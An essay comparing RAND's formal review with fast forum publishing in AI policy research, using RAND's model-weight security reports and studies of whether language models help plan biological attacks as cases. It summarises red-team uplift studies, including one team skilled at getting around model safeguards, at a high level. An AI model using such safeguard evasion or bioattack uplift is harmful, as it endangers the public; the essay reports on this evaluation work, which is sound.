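# Formal Review at RAND and Fast Forum Publishing in AI Policy Research

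## How a RAND report and a forum post get published

AI policy research is analysis meant to help governments and companies decide what to do about artificial intelligence, such as which models to test or how well to guard them. Much of it comes from think tanks, and much of the rest comes from people who write online, some of whom also work at think tanks or AI companies. Think tanks such as RAND use pre-publication review, in which experts who did not write a report criticise it and the authors answer them before release. On a forum, readers criticise a post after it is published, which is called post-publication review. The order matters because most decisions stay open only for a limited time, called the policy window, and analysis that arrives later cannot affect them.

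RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces at the Douglas Aircraft Company, and became an independent nonprofit two years later. In 2023 it had 1,025 research staff, more than half with doctorates. Some of its AI work is done at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which RAND formed from two earlier centers. CAST studies the security of AI systems, the computing power they need, and the biological risks they could add to. It is also developing AI analysts to do its own research "at machine speed and scale".

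LessWrong is a public discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for essays on human reasoning, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The two sites share the same software, so a post goes through nearly the same steps on both.

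### RAND's standards

RAND's name for the checks that a research product passes before release is quality assurance. The yardstick is a set of standards that RAND first issued in 1997 and revised in 1999, 2003, 2009 and 2022. The current version, RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), has six headings:

- Engagement: the team talks with people who have a stake in the work, including people other than the sponsor.
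- Inclusion: the team takes in the full range of scientific and policy views on the question, portrays them accurately and weighs them by the evidence.
- Relevance: the work is useful for an important problem. RAND's list of what this involves includes being timely, actionable and feasible.
- Rigor: the methods suit the question, and the recommendations follow from the findings.
- Transparency: the team reports its purpose, funding, assumptions, data, methods and limitations as fully as it can.
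- Legitimacy: the research is ethical and independent, and the researchers avoid conflicts of interest.

The 2022 revision gave more weight to relevance. It also reworded the standards to cover how a project is conducted as well as the finished document.

A late report therefore falls short of RAND's own standards. Under its relevance standard, RAND warns teams that they might have to change their questions, data or methods as circumstances change. However, it calls the six standards mutually reinforcing and gives no rule for when they conflict, such as when another round of interviews would make a report sounder but too late to use.

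### From kickoff to release

RAND applies the standards at three points: project kickoff, in-progress review and review of the finished product.

At kickoff the team settles its question and scope. A paying client makes the final decision on the question. Jason Matheny, who became RAND's chief executive in 2022, told Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that sponsors own the question and RAND owns the results, but that RAND persuades the sponsor to accept a better framing perhaps a third of the time. Much of CAST's work has no sponsor of this kind, because RAND initiates it with donors' money. The center can therefore choose a question with a particular decision in mind, but there may be no client expecting the answer on a given date.

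In-progress review happens during the research, so a critic who objects to the choice of data can still get it changed without undoing months of work. RAND has published much less about this stage than about the last one.

Most of the public detail on the final stage comes from an undated RAND job advertisement, *Research Operations Administrator II*, for a quality assurance coordinator in CAST's parent division, Global and Emerging Risks. The coordinator tracks each document, deals with its reviewers and arranges payment for those from outside RAND. Staff check the text for proper attribution, using the plagiarism-detection program iThenticate where needed. Before the document can go to the publications department, the coordinator must collect approvals from the authors, the reviewers, the division's management and the quality assurance manager, a senior role open to RAND researchers. The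 communications department and a production editor then take it through to release.

Any of those four parties can presumably hold up a report by withholding approval. RAND does not publicly explain who prevails when an author and a reviewer cannot agree. It also does not say who picks the reviewers, although the quality assurance manager is the most likely person. Think tanks commonly state in writing who does this. On Think Tanks, a site about how such institutions work, sets out a model procedure for mandatory written review that includes naming the person who designates reviewers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also publish their instructions to reviewers. Their reviewers receive the complete draft and the original statement of task only after all the authors are satisfied with the draft.

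RAND names reviewers in its reports. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) thanks two, Michael Vermeer and Michael Sulmeyer, as well as a communications analyst who worked on the prose. Readers can look up the reviewers and judge whether they know the subject, but the reviewers' objections and the changes the authors made in response stay private.

RAND publishes no figure for how long the process takes. The coordinator gives authors a timeline for each document and tells them when it changes, which suggests that the time varies a good deal. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) says its own report review takes roughly three to six months, depending on the report's size and scope. Its procedure differs from RAND's, so this range is at best a hint of RAND's timing.

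Reviewers in this kind of process are well placed to catch a recommendation that does not follow from the findings, because both are on the page. Missing data are harder to spot. RAND (2011) retracted a report on marijuana dispensaries and crime in Los Angeles that left out the city police department's figures. The report had gone through one internal and one external review, according to the Los Angeles Times.

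### Different products, different promises

The full procedure applies to research reports. RAND also publishes shorter and earlier work, and it makes a different promise for each series.

| Series | Purpose | What RAND promises about review |
|---|---|---|
| Research report | Research findings and objective analysis | Every report undergoes rigorous peer review |
| Expert insights (formerly perspectives) | Perspectives on timely policy issues | The series statement does not mention peer review, but RAND's general quality assurance applies |
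| Working paper | Early findings, open to informal comment | RAND approves circulation, but may not have fully edited the paper or sent it to peer reviewers |
| Commentary | Researchers' views, drawing on their expertise and often on reviewed work | No promise of peer review for the piece itself |

RAND states on the web page of each research report, including that of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that the report has been peer reviewed. Expert insights are reviewed too, although a reader comparing the two series statements might conclude otherwise. RAND tells job applicants that every publication, database or major briefing completes a rigorous quality assurance process. For expert insights, RAND publicly commits only to this general process, which may or may not include outside experts.

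Expert insights can come out quickly and still contain original research. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers test models whose parameters anyone can download. They covered 37 families of models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026, and found that only one met all four of the testing approaches they propose. RAND published the piece on May 4, 2026, days after that period ended, so any checks it went through did not add months.

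Commentary is even less formal. In the RAND interview *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), the researcher William Marcellino predicts that the value of information work will "explode". This is an informed opinion and should not be cited as a RAND finding.

RAND has graded its products like this for most of its history. *Policy Issues in Quality Assurance* (Brook, 1975) appeared in a series of papers that ran from 1948 to 2003 and did not require rigorous peer review. From 1993 to 2003 RAND also issued "unrestricted drafts", such as *Neighborhoods, Poverty and Children's Well-being*. It approved these for circulation, usually without formal editing or peer review, and now uses working papers for much the same purpose. So "RAND found" can refer to documents that were checked to very different degrees, and readers need the series name to tell how thoroughly.

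### A worked example: *Securing AI Model Weights*

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's restrictions. In late 2023, RAND published a working paper on how AI companies could prevent such theft, with "Interim Report" in its title. The full research report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), followed in May. Its two peer reviewers were Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND, who also reviewed the 2026 report on algorithmic insights.

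Review surely accounts for some of the roughly half a year between the two versions, but the authors were also still working on the text. The final report cites a safety framework that OpenAI published in December 2023 and a United Nations resolution from March 2024. Its figures for the cost of training large models come from Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, which came out that April. Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley also joined the list of authors, while Matheny, an author of the interim version, moved to the acknowledgments.

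The research was slow by design. The team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff at AI companies. It asked experts to score how feasible each method of attack would be for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. It then showed them the tentative scores, invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. The team therefore received much of the expert criticism during the study, before any formal reviewer signed off. RAND does not state how many of the interviews and workshops came after the interim paper, or when the reviewers received the draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the half-year went to research and how much to review.

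The number of attack methods barely changed between the working paper and the final report. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, which covered the working paper, gave approximately 40. The final report has 38, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company that co-author Dan Lahav heads. The difference may be just rounding. Readers who needed the general picture in 2023 could get it from the working paper, but they had to rely on a document that RAND had not promised to peer review.

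RAND revised the report in June 2024, after its release. It added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and added material to an appendix, and it recorded these changes in a note at the front.

### How a forum post appears

A forum post starts as a draft in the site's editor or in a shared document. Many authors send the draft to a few colleagues or friends and thank them by name at the top of the post. This private feedback can be as expert as any review a think tank arranges, and it can persuade the author to drop a bad post. But it is optional, and the author chooses the critics and may ignore them. Readers usually cannot tell whether a person who was thanked agreed with the argument or tried to talk the author out of it.

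An established forum user can publish a post with one click, and nobody checks it first. On LessWrong, a moderator looks at a new user's first post before other readers can see it. This keeps out spam, incoherent theories and a lot of text written by chatbots. The moderator is checking whether the post belongs on the site, so a clearly written post with a wrong number in it will pass. Personal blogs and newsletters do not have this step.

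Moderators also decide where a post appears. On LessWrong they put some posts on the front page and leave others in the author's personal section, where fewer people see them. Their guidelines favour writing that will still be useful in some years and is meant more to explain than to persuade. A post urging a particular vote on a bill next week fits them poorly, so AI policy analysis can be public within minutes and still reach few readers on the site. Moderators on both forums can also warn or ban users who break the rules of conduct.

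Readers then vote the post up or down, which changes its score, called karma. Users with more karma can cast heavier votes. The usual front-page ranking weighs a post's karma against its age, so votes in the first day or two matter most. Several early downvotes can push a post off the front page, though anyone with the link can still read it. Upvotes are weak evidence that a post is correct, since voters may not have checked its claims or even finished reading it. For comments, both sites have separate votes for whether the comment is worth reading and whether the voter agrees with it.

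Most post-publication review happens in the comments. Any registered user can write one, including a specialist whom neither the author nor a review manager would have thought to invite. Comments appear publicly below the post, so later readers can weigh an objection against the author's reply. However, nobody is assigned to comment, so a long technical post may draw a few remarks on its introduction and none on its calculations. Silence can mean that readers found no error or that nobody looked. Authors don't have to reply, and on LessWrong those with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts.

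The author can edit a post at any time without asking anyone, so they can fix a mistake within hours of a commenter finding it, far faster than RAND could reissue a report. Careful authors mark what they changed, but the software does not require it. A correction also does not reach the people who read the first version and have already passed it on. LessWrong holds a more deliberate review, in which users nominate, criticise and vote on the best posts of a given year. It begins about a year after those posts appeared, by which time many opportunities to influence policy have passed.

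## The arguments for speed and for review

### The case for speed

People who favour fast publication usually argue that research should reach policymakers while they are paying attention. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, made this argument in *The current bottleneck is political will*, an EA Forum post from summer 2026. The author wrote that Anthropic's Fable 5 model had just opened "a brief window of attention" among policymakers, and "preferred to ship quickly" rather than too late. The author also warned that some of the post's claims might not survive further thought.

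CeSIA had already missed one opportunity earlier in the year, when Anthropic's Mythos model drew governments' attention to AI-assisted hacking. The author admits that CeSIA was "too slow" to make use of that attention, and concludes that the analysis and the relationships should be ready before the next such event. But work prepared in advance can also go through review in advance, so the episode is a better argument for choosing topics early than for skipping review, at least when someone can guess the topic.

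A related worry is that findings about AI go out of date during review. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimates in *The closing window for AI governance* that effective capability grows 12- to 15-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, it would grow about 3.5-fold in six months. Sella Nevo, who directs CAST, said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that models "couldn't really do much" when the center began evaluating them three years earlier. They can now work with automated laboratories from start to finish, without human help, to design and make potentially dangerous products.

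A policy recommendation can become outdated during review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose a report recommends regulating models that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and then spends eight months in review. If that trend holds, developers will by then be able to get the same performance with about half that amount.

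Some findings last much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their 2026 report on the security levels and attacker classes in RAND's 2024 report on model weights, and they describe their framework as an extension of the older one. A test of what the best model could do in 2024 would have been little use to them.

Some questions could take longer to settle than any review would take. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks could easily take decades, and suggested "early release and iteration" alongside the research. Its example was AI companies' if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. Many of these are vague and openly preliminary, so that companies can try them and fix what goes wrong. Forum posts and RAND working papers can also be released early and revised.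 This approach is riskier for advice on legislation, because a legislature may not return to a law for years.

Academic journals are the slowest option. In a LessWrong discussion about reviewing alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), one researcher wrote that people consider a turnaround of about four months good. The researcher also complained that journals and conferences have few reviewers who know the field, so their reviews dwell on distractions. The complaint is fair for journals, but RAND chooses reviewers for each report and does not have to wait for a journal editor.

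### Open comment against two referees

Some LessWrong users think open comment is both faster and better than formal review. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, argued in *Online discussion is better than pre publication peer review* (2017) that every specialist on a forum can see all the unfiltered work in their field, and only one of them needs to notice a promising piece and point others to it. Readers from outside the specialty can rely on the votes and comments. Dai also thought that critics take more care in public than as anonymous referees, because they face greater consequences for an ill-considered comment.

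Several readers disagreed. Dai had claimed that spotting cranks and old ideas takes little effort, but one commenter replied that it takes so much that academics gave up. Another commenter had published an article after two anonymous reviewers found important flaws in it. The journal had made each reviewer look for problems and write a couple of pages, and the commenter thought people might have ignored the article if it had gone straight online. A forum regular added that getting no response to a post was very discouraging, and that journals at least offer researchers a kind of status many of them want.

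In the same exchange, Dai conceded that online discussion probably works well partly because no money depends on it, and expected it to become politicised if funders used it to award grants. This matters for AI policy analysis, where money is often at stake from the start. A company that would lose from a proposal has a strong incentive to have its own people comment on it.

The argument came up again after David Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023). Krueger, a machine learning academic, had been urging AI safety researchers outside universities to publish in the field's conferences and journals. They told him that publishing was a lot of work and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger answered that they were missing people with valuable expertise whom they had never met. He also suspected, "cynically", that staying out of journals protected them from more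 skilled competitors.

A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". Another thought that getting results into a conference could, for some projects, halve the research and discussion that gets done. This commenter also read neuroscience papers closely and wrote to their authors. Some replied that perhaps nobody else had read the paper in detail except close collaborators and the referees.

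Others sided with Krueger. One had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, who could not tell what the articles meant, let alone whether they were wrong. Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, said reviewers would quickly demolish some forum work because it repeats research its authors have never heard of.

Krueger and his critics were arguing about technical papers. Their points about delay and duplicated work also apply to policy research, but their points about audiences are of limited use there, because policy authors have to reach officials, who probably read neither conference papers nor LessWrong comments.

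### The case for review

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in detail for review in a June 2023 blog essay about research in effective altruism. He describes six features of academic publishing. An independent publisher handles the work, and review takes place before publication. The reviewers are anonymous and are leading specialists, at least two of them write reports, and the work can be rejected.

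Thorstad favors review mainly because very few readers can check a specialist's work themselves, so they need someone qualified to check it first. Anonymity lets that reviewer be frank. He thinks public reviewers are under pressure to agree with the movement's views, because most of their readers will be committed members. Reviewers also need the power to reject work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has paid for reviews of its own reports, but Thorstad had never heard of it scrapping one after a bad review.

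He admits that his own essay went through no such checks. He spends perhaps four hours on an average blog post and four months on an average paper, and he advises readers to trust the papers more.

Thorstad cites three studies as evidence that review works. In Mark Ware's survey of researchers, 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and 89% thought it had improved their last published paper. Li and Agha (2015) found that among projects the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2005, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations, even though the comparison excluded unfunded proposals. Card and DellaVigna (2020) followed papers submitted to four top economics journals and found that those with stronger referee recommendations later received more citations.

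These studies cover journals and grants, not think tanks, and they do not measure accuracy. Ware's respondents gave opinions about a system in which they had built their careers, and a paper can collect citations because its subject is popular, or even because it is wrong. The other two studies do show that reviewers can often predict which work researchers will use, but they do not show whether reviewers can predict what will be useful to a government.

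Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready* (2016) predicted that, without reviewers, readers would rely on popularity and Twitter followings to find good work. It accepted that prestigious journals favour well-known names, but thought that an unknown researcher could still get a paper into one. It also mentioned an admittedly contrived experiment in which accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after review. The worry about popularity also applies to forums, where a famous author's post can collect the early votes that keep it on the front page.

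### How far RAND meets the academic standard

RAND meets only part of Thorstad's standard, although it comes much closer than a forum does.

| Thorstad's standard | RAND research report | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Independent publisher | No, RAND publishes its own reports | No, the author publishes it, often on a site devoted to one cause |
| Review before release | Yes | Only if the author asks for it |
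| Specialist reviewers | Apparently, going by those RAND names | Anyone can comment |
| Anonymous reviewers | No, the finished report names them | Some commenters use pseudonyms, but everyone can read what they write |
| At least two reviewers | Yes, in the three reports discussed here | No minimum |
| Power to reject | Reviewers must approve, but RAND publishes no figures on refusals | None |

Some reviewers are the authors' colleagues. Michael Vermeer, for example, reviewed both RAND's 2024 report on model weights and its 2026 successor. Two authors also worked on both reports. In another report, RAND thanked Ben Buchanan and Sasha Romanosky for their reviews.

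A reviewer who works with the authors and will be named in the report has some reason to be polite. But a bad report would also hurt the reviewer, who shares RAND's reputation, while an anonymous journal referee loses little by being careless. RAND does not say whether authors know who their reviewers are before publication, which would affect how frank the reviewers can be.

The bigger difference is probably that RAND publishes its own research. A journal loses almost nothing by rejecting a paper. RAND has already paid for the research, sometimes with a client's money, so it has good reason to fix a weak report rather than drop it. RAND research reports are peer reviewed, but an academic may take the phrase to imply more than RAND promises.

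### Paying for outside reviewers

A May 2026 post on the EA Forum suggested that effective altruist organisations pay outside experts to review their work. Reviewers would see research proposals as well as drafts, so they could catch an avoidable error before anyone spent months on it. The post argued that outside reviewers could have prevented some errors in research by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, on the length of tasks AI can complete. The author also expected better research to persuade more people, including officials who doubt that human-level AI is close.

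In the comments, people disputed how long a review should take and how much it should cost. The post had recommended a commercial service that offered reviews in ten days. A mathematician replied that journals usually give referees 60 to 90 days, and that the whole process tends to take at least six months. Their last review had taken 10 to 15 hours, which would be worth about $300 to $500 at an academic salary. The post's author had suggested $150 to $250. Another commenter asked two AI models for the market rate and got answers from $400 to $1,400 per review.

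Even at the top of that range, two reviews would cost less than $3,000, which is small compared with the salaries paid to produce a think tank report. Finding two qualified reviewers who are free this month is harder than paying them, and money only partly solves that problem. The mathematician would probably have turned down a paid review that took up the only weekend before the deadline.

The post contained a mistake. Its author had assumed that a well-known academic publisher ran the paid service, which used the publisher's name heavily, and Google's Gemini had wrongly confirmed this. A reader, Clara Torres Latorre, pointed out the error in the comments, and the author added a correction on May 27. Open comment thus led to the correction of a post that argued for formal review, although an outside reviewer might have caught the error before anyone followed the advice.

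Formal review can also be made faster. The National Academies produce "rapid expert consultations", and one from 2026 still had five named reviewers from companies, a university and a nonprofit. The reviewers did not see the final draft, and the Academies did not ask them to endorse its conclusions. One of them, Phil Venables, was also among the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report. Organisations that want fast expert criticism may often be asking the same few people.

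### The case for advocacy over research

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, thought the field needed less research of either kind. In a 2025 series on the EA Forum, he argued that AI policy already had more good ideas than anyone was presenting to politicians. He used staff pages and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He kept the list private and had to estimate how some people divided their time. The head of CeSIA cites the same ratio and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates for each researcher.

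Green-Lowe ranks work by how far it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, lobbying for one is one step, drafting it is two, and commenting on someone else's proposal is three. He places many research papers four steps away, which means they have no effect unless other people complete the remaining steps. His examples include a 73-page RAND report from 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. The report mainly recommends further research, and he found nothing in it that a particular official could act on.

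He also thinks a proposal's quality matters less than researchers suppose, since a mediocre policy can pass if it has strong backing and AI is prominent in the news, while an excellent one can fail for lack of attention. His meetings suggested that Congress needed basic facts more than new findings. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

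Both authors acknowledged that they had a stake in this argument. CeSIA does the kind of work its head wants more of, and most of AI safety's institutional donors had declined to fund Green-Lowe's group. Advocates also need research to show people. CeSIA's head uses the same experimental paper on misbehaving AI models in every presentation to policymakers, and warns that advocates lose credibility when they make a bad recommendation. So even if the field hired more advocates, it would still have to decide how carefully to check what they hand out.

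### Putting numbers on the disagreement

A small calculation shows where supporters of speed and of review disagree. All of its inputs are invented.

Usefulness = chance of arriving in time × chance of being right × chance of being believed

| Version | In time | Right | Believed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.189 |
| Reviewed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.216 |

The reviewed version is slightly ahead. It falls behind if its chance of arriving in time drops below 0.35, because 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.6 is also 0.189. If the window is only a few weeks, the chance could easily be lower than that. For a law that takes two years to pass, the chance might be 0.8, and the reviewed version would be far ahead.

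Most of the reviewed version's advantage comes from credibility. If officials gave both versions the same credibility, 0.3, the reviewed version's score would drop to 0.108. Review would then be worth the delay only if fast work were right less than 40% of the time. Preventing errors is therefore enough to justify review only if the gap in accuracy is much larger than the one assumed here.

Green-Lowe would presumably want a fourth factor, the chance that anyone brings the work to an official. If that chance is 0.1 for both versions, the reviewed one is still worth more, but neither is worth much.

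The formula also leaves out the harm from wrong advice. The chance that advice arrives in time, is wrong and convinces officials is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 for the fast version and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024 for the reviewed one. If wrong advice does as much harm as right advice does good, subtracting these figures from the formula's results gives 0.108 for the fast version and 0.192 for the reviewed one. The reviewed version would then score higher as long as its chance of arriving in time stayed above 0.225.

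## Which process catches errors

Supporters of review assume that reviewed work is right more often than fast work. Research on whether AI could help people carry out biological attacks offers some evidence. RAND, other think tanks and LessWrong users have all written about the question, critics have examined several of the publications closely, and later experiments have tested some of the claims.

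### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, is a red-team study, in which people act as attackers to find out what real ones could do. It tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet alone.

RAND published preliminary findings on October 16, 2023, and final results on January 25, 2024. In the October version, Mouton and colleagues reported that models could produce concerning text, but left the practical effect to future research. Both versions are in the research report series, whereas the interim paper on model weights was a working paper. Readers therefore could not tell from the series name that the October findings were unfinished.

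The main comparison covered 12 teams of three people. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. RAND randomly assigned four teams to a control group with only internet access and gave the other eight the internet plus one of two unnamed models from 2023. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. They then met for two days, explained their highest and lowest scores to one another, and gave final scores. RAND combined the biology and security scores so that a plan had to do well on both to rank highly.

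Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and the experts judged no plan satisfactory. RAND wrote that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

With only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, and 0.8 points is nearly a quarter of the control group's average. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team that was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, but RAND attributed this mostly to the team's own reading. That team's plan also did not go through the experts' discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point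 on average.

Matthew Walsh (2024) criticised the study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March. Walsh took RAND's conclusion to be that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, and thought this might be an overstatement because the study had only measured planning. Walsh also correctly pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants, though a significant result would have meant that models made the plans slightly worse.

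Mouton and colleagues had acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that they had not measured how far models were from being useful, and that the participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. However, their first key finding was that attack planning "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier", which a nonsignificant difference between 12 teams cannot establish. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter for policy readers, likewise described the models as "not capable" of helping.

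Both the report's strong wording and an arithmetic error got through review. The report gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 percent. The error does not affect the experiment, and the correct figure is also tiny, but a simple calculation could have caught it. Walsh's article also mistakenly describes the extra team as adept at interpreting research about language models, when RAND meant research in biology.

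OpenAI ran a similar experiment and posted the results itself, reporting that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit. According to Walsh, critics objected to OpenAI's statistical correction, without which the benefit would have been significant. Readers found a weakness in both studies, even though RAND's had gone through formal review.

### How the finding aged

RAND's result applied to models available in the summer of 2023. In June 2025, RAND issued a working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, that reached a much more worrying conclusion about newer models. Brent and McKelvey (2025) held dialogues with three models from 2024 and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through a hazardous laboratory task. They also disputed the common view that such work depends on tacit knowledge, hands-on skill that people cannot easily put into words.

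RAND republished the work on December 31, 2025, as the expert insights paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. By then the models were at least a year old. The June abstract had ended with a warning that it might already be too late to introduce better tests. In the December abstract, the authors wrote instead that broader interventions might still be needed. RAND does not explain what happened between the versions, so the change could have come from reviewers, editors or the authors.

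The newer paper contradicts the red-team study less directly than its title suggests. Mouton and colleagues asked whether models helped more than the internet did, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether models could give correct guidance. Brent and McKelvey's abstracts mention no comparison group using only a search engine. Dialogues like theirs can show what a model can explain, but not how much it adds to what people could find online.

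Two experiments published in February 2026 did have such a comparison group, and they got very different results:

- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with the internet only. An analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.
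- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores, they also did better than experts who had used only the internet.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review of the field, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

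Hong and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, and the people who judged the tasks did not know which group a participant was in, but the trial's data still contained a misleading count. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the trial had recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials for one task. Many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked.

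Twelve people succeeded at that task. The success rate for the hands-on stage appears to be 21% when measured against 56, but could be as high as 41% when measured against 29. Poor advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that readers might have blamed on a lack of laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could show a larger effect.

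They published this in a newsletter almost nine months after the trial's results came out. The problem was in the notebooks, so a referee with only the paper could hardly have found it. Post-publication review worked in this case because Hong's team had kept detailed records and outsiders with the right expertise could use them.

RAND's conclusion was reasonable for the models it tested, though too strongly worded. It is a poor guide to current models. Access to a model helps novices do far better on computer-based tasks, but its effect on laboratory work remains uncertain. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described OpenAI's newest flagship model as highly capable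 in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier models.

### A forum post that checked a policy paper

A missing control group was also the main complaint in a long 2023 LessWrong post about whether the evidence on AI and bioterrorism was science or propaganda. The pseudonymous author looked up every citation about biological risk in one policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. That paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

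The paper had more than 20 authors, who thanked nine people for feedback. The acknowledgments do not mention formal peer review. They also state that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim, so the number of authors is little evidence that many people checked the citations.

The LessWrong author wanted evidence that models give people information they could not easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. None of the citations provided good evidence of either. The strongest were statements from Anthropic, but these rested on data that outsiders could not see. Several others led back to one exercise in which students questioned chatbots, with no comparison group using a search engine. The author concluded that the paper "vastly misrepresents the state of the evidence" and noted that Open Philanthropy had funded much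 of the cited work as well as GovAI.

The post also criticised a newer experiment, which the policy paper had not cited, on the same grounds. One of that experiment's authors replied in the comments, speaking only personally. The author agreed that a Google search control would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the experiment did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk, but still thought its main point about future models was right.

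Other readers found problems with the post itself. Several pointed out that the policy paper was about future models and did not propose banning current ones. Seger and colleagues had written that current AI had arguably not passed the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. The post's author conceded that this distinction deserved more attention, but replied that the paper drew on claims about the distant future to support policies that would start soon.

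The post had also treated praise from AI policy people as a sign that the paper was well regarded. A reader noticed that all four people the post linked to were co-authors. One of them joined the discussion and denied that their comments had praised the paper, but thought the criticism of the biorisk literature was valid. Another commenter had found research funded by Open Philanthropy that argued AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, which weakened the suggestion that the funder was paying for a particular answer.

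A SecureBio employee pointed out that researchers in this field sometimes hold back their best evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. The post's author answered that anyone who wants a law passed based on secret evidence should meet an especially high standard in the reasoning they do publish. Formal review could help here because a think tank, unlike a forum, can show sensitive material to a few trusted reviewers.

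A formal reviewer might have caught the weak citations, but only by reading the sources. RAND's attribution checks would not necessarily catch them, because a passage can credit its source properly and still misreport what the source found. The LessWrong author needed many thousands of words to cover one topic in one paper, and declined to check the remaining citations without being paid. The paper's introduction also reverses its own argument when it warns that risks could become so severe that the benefits of open release "outweigh the costs". More than 20 authors and nine commenters missed this error.

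RAND's study included a control group, which this literature had lacked. The team had to decide to include one before the experiment began, so reviewers of the finished report could not have added it.

### Publishing the reviewers' own estimates

GovAI later tried a method between private review and open comment. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic if AI could coach people through both laboratory work and planning. The report went through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting events) then gave their own estimates, which GovAI published next to Righetti's.

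| Median estimate | Righetti | Experts and forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year, before the AI advance | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Chance per year, after it | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 90% range for the chance after it | 0.15% to 13% | 0.1% to 3.3% |
| Expected deaths per year, after it | 14,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers expected fewer deaths, but both columns imply that the annual chance would rise six- or sevenfold. Readers can also see that both sides were very unsure of the absolute numbers, whereas RAND's process gives readers no comparable information.

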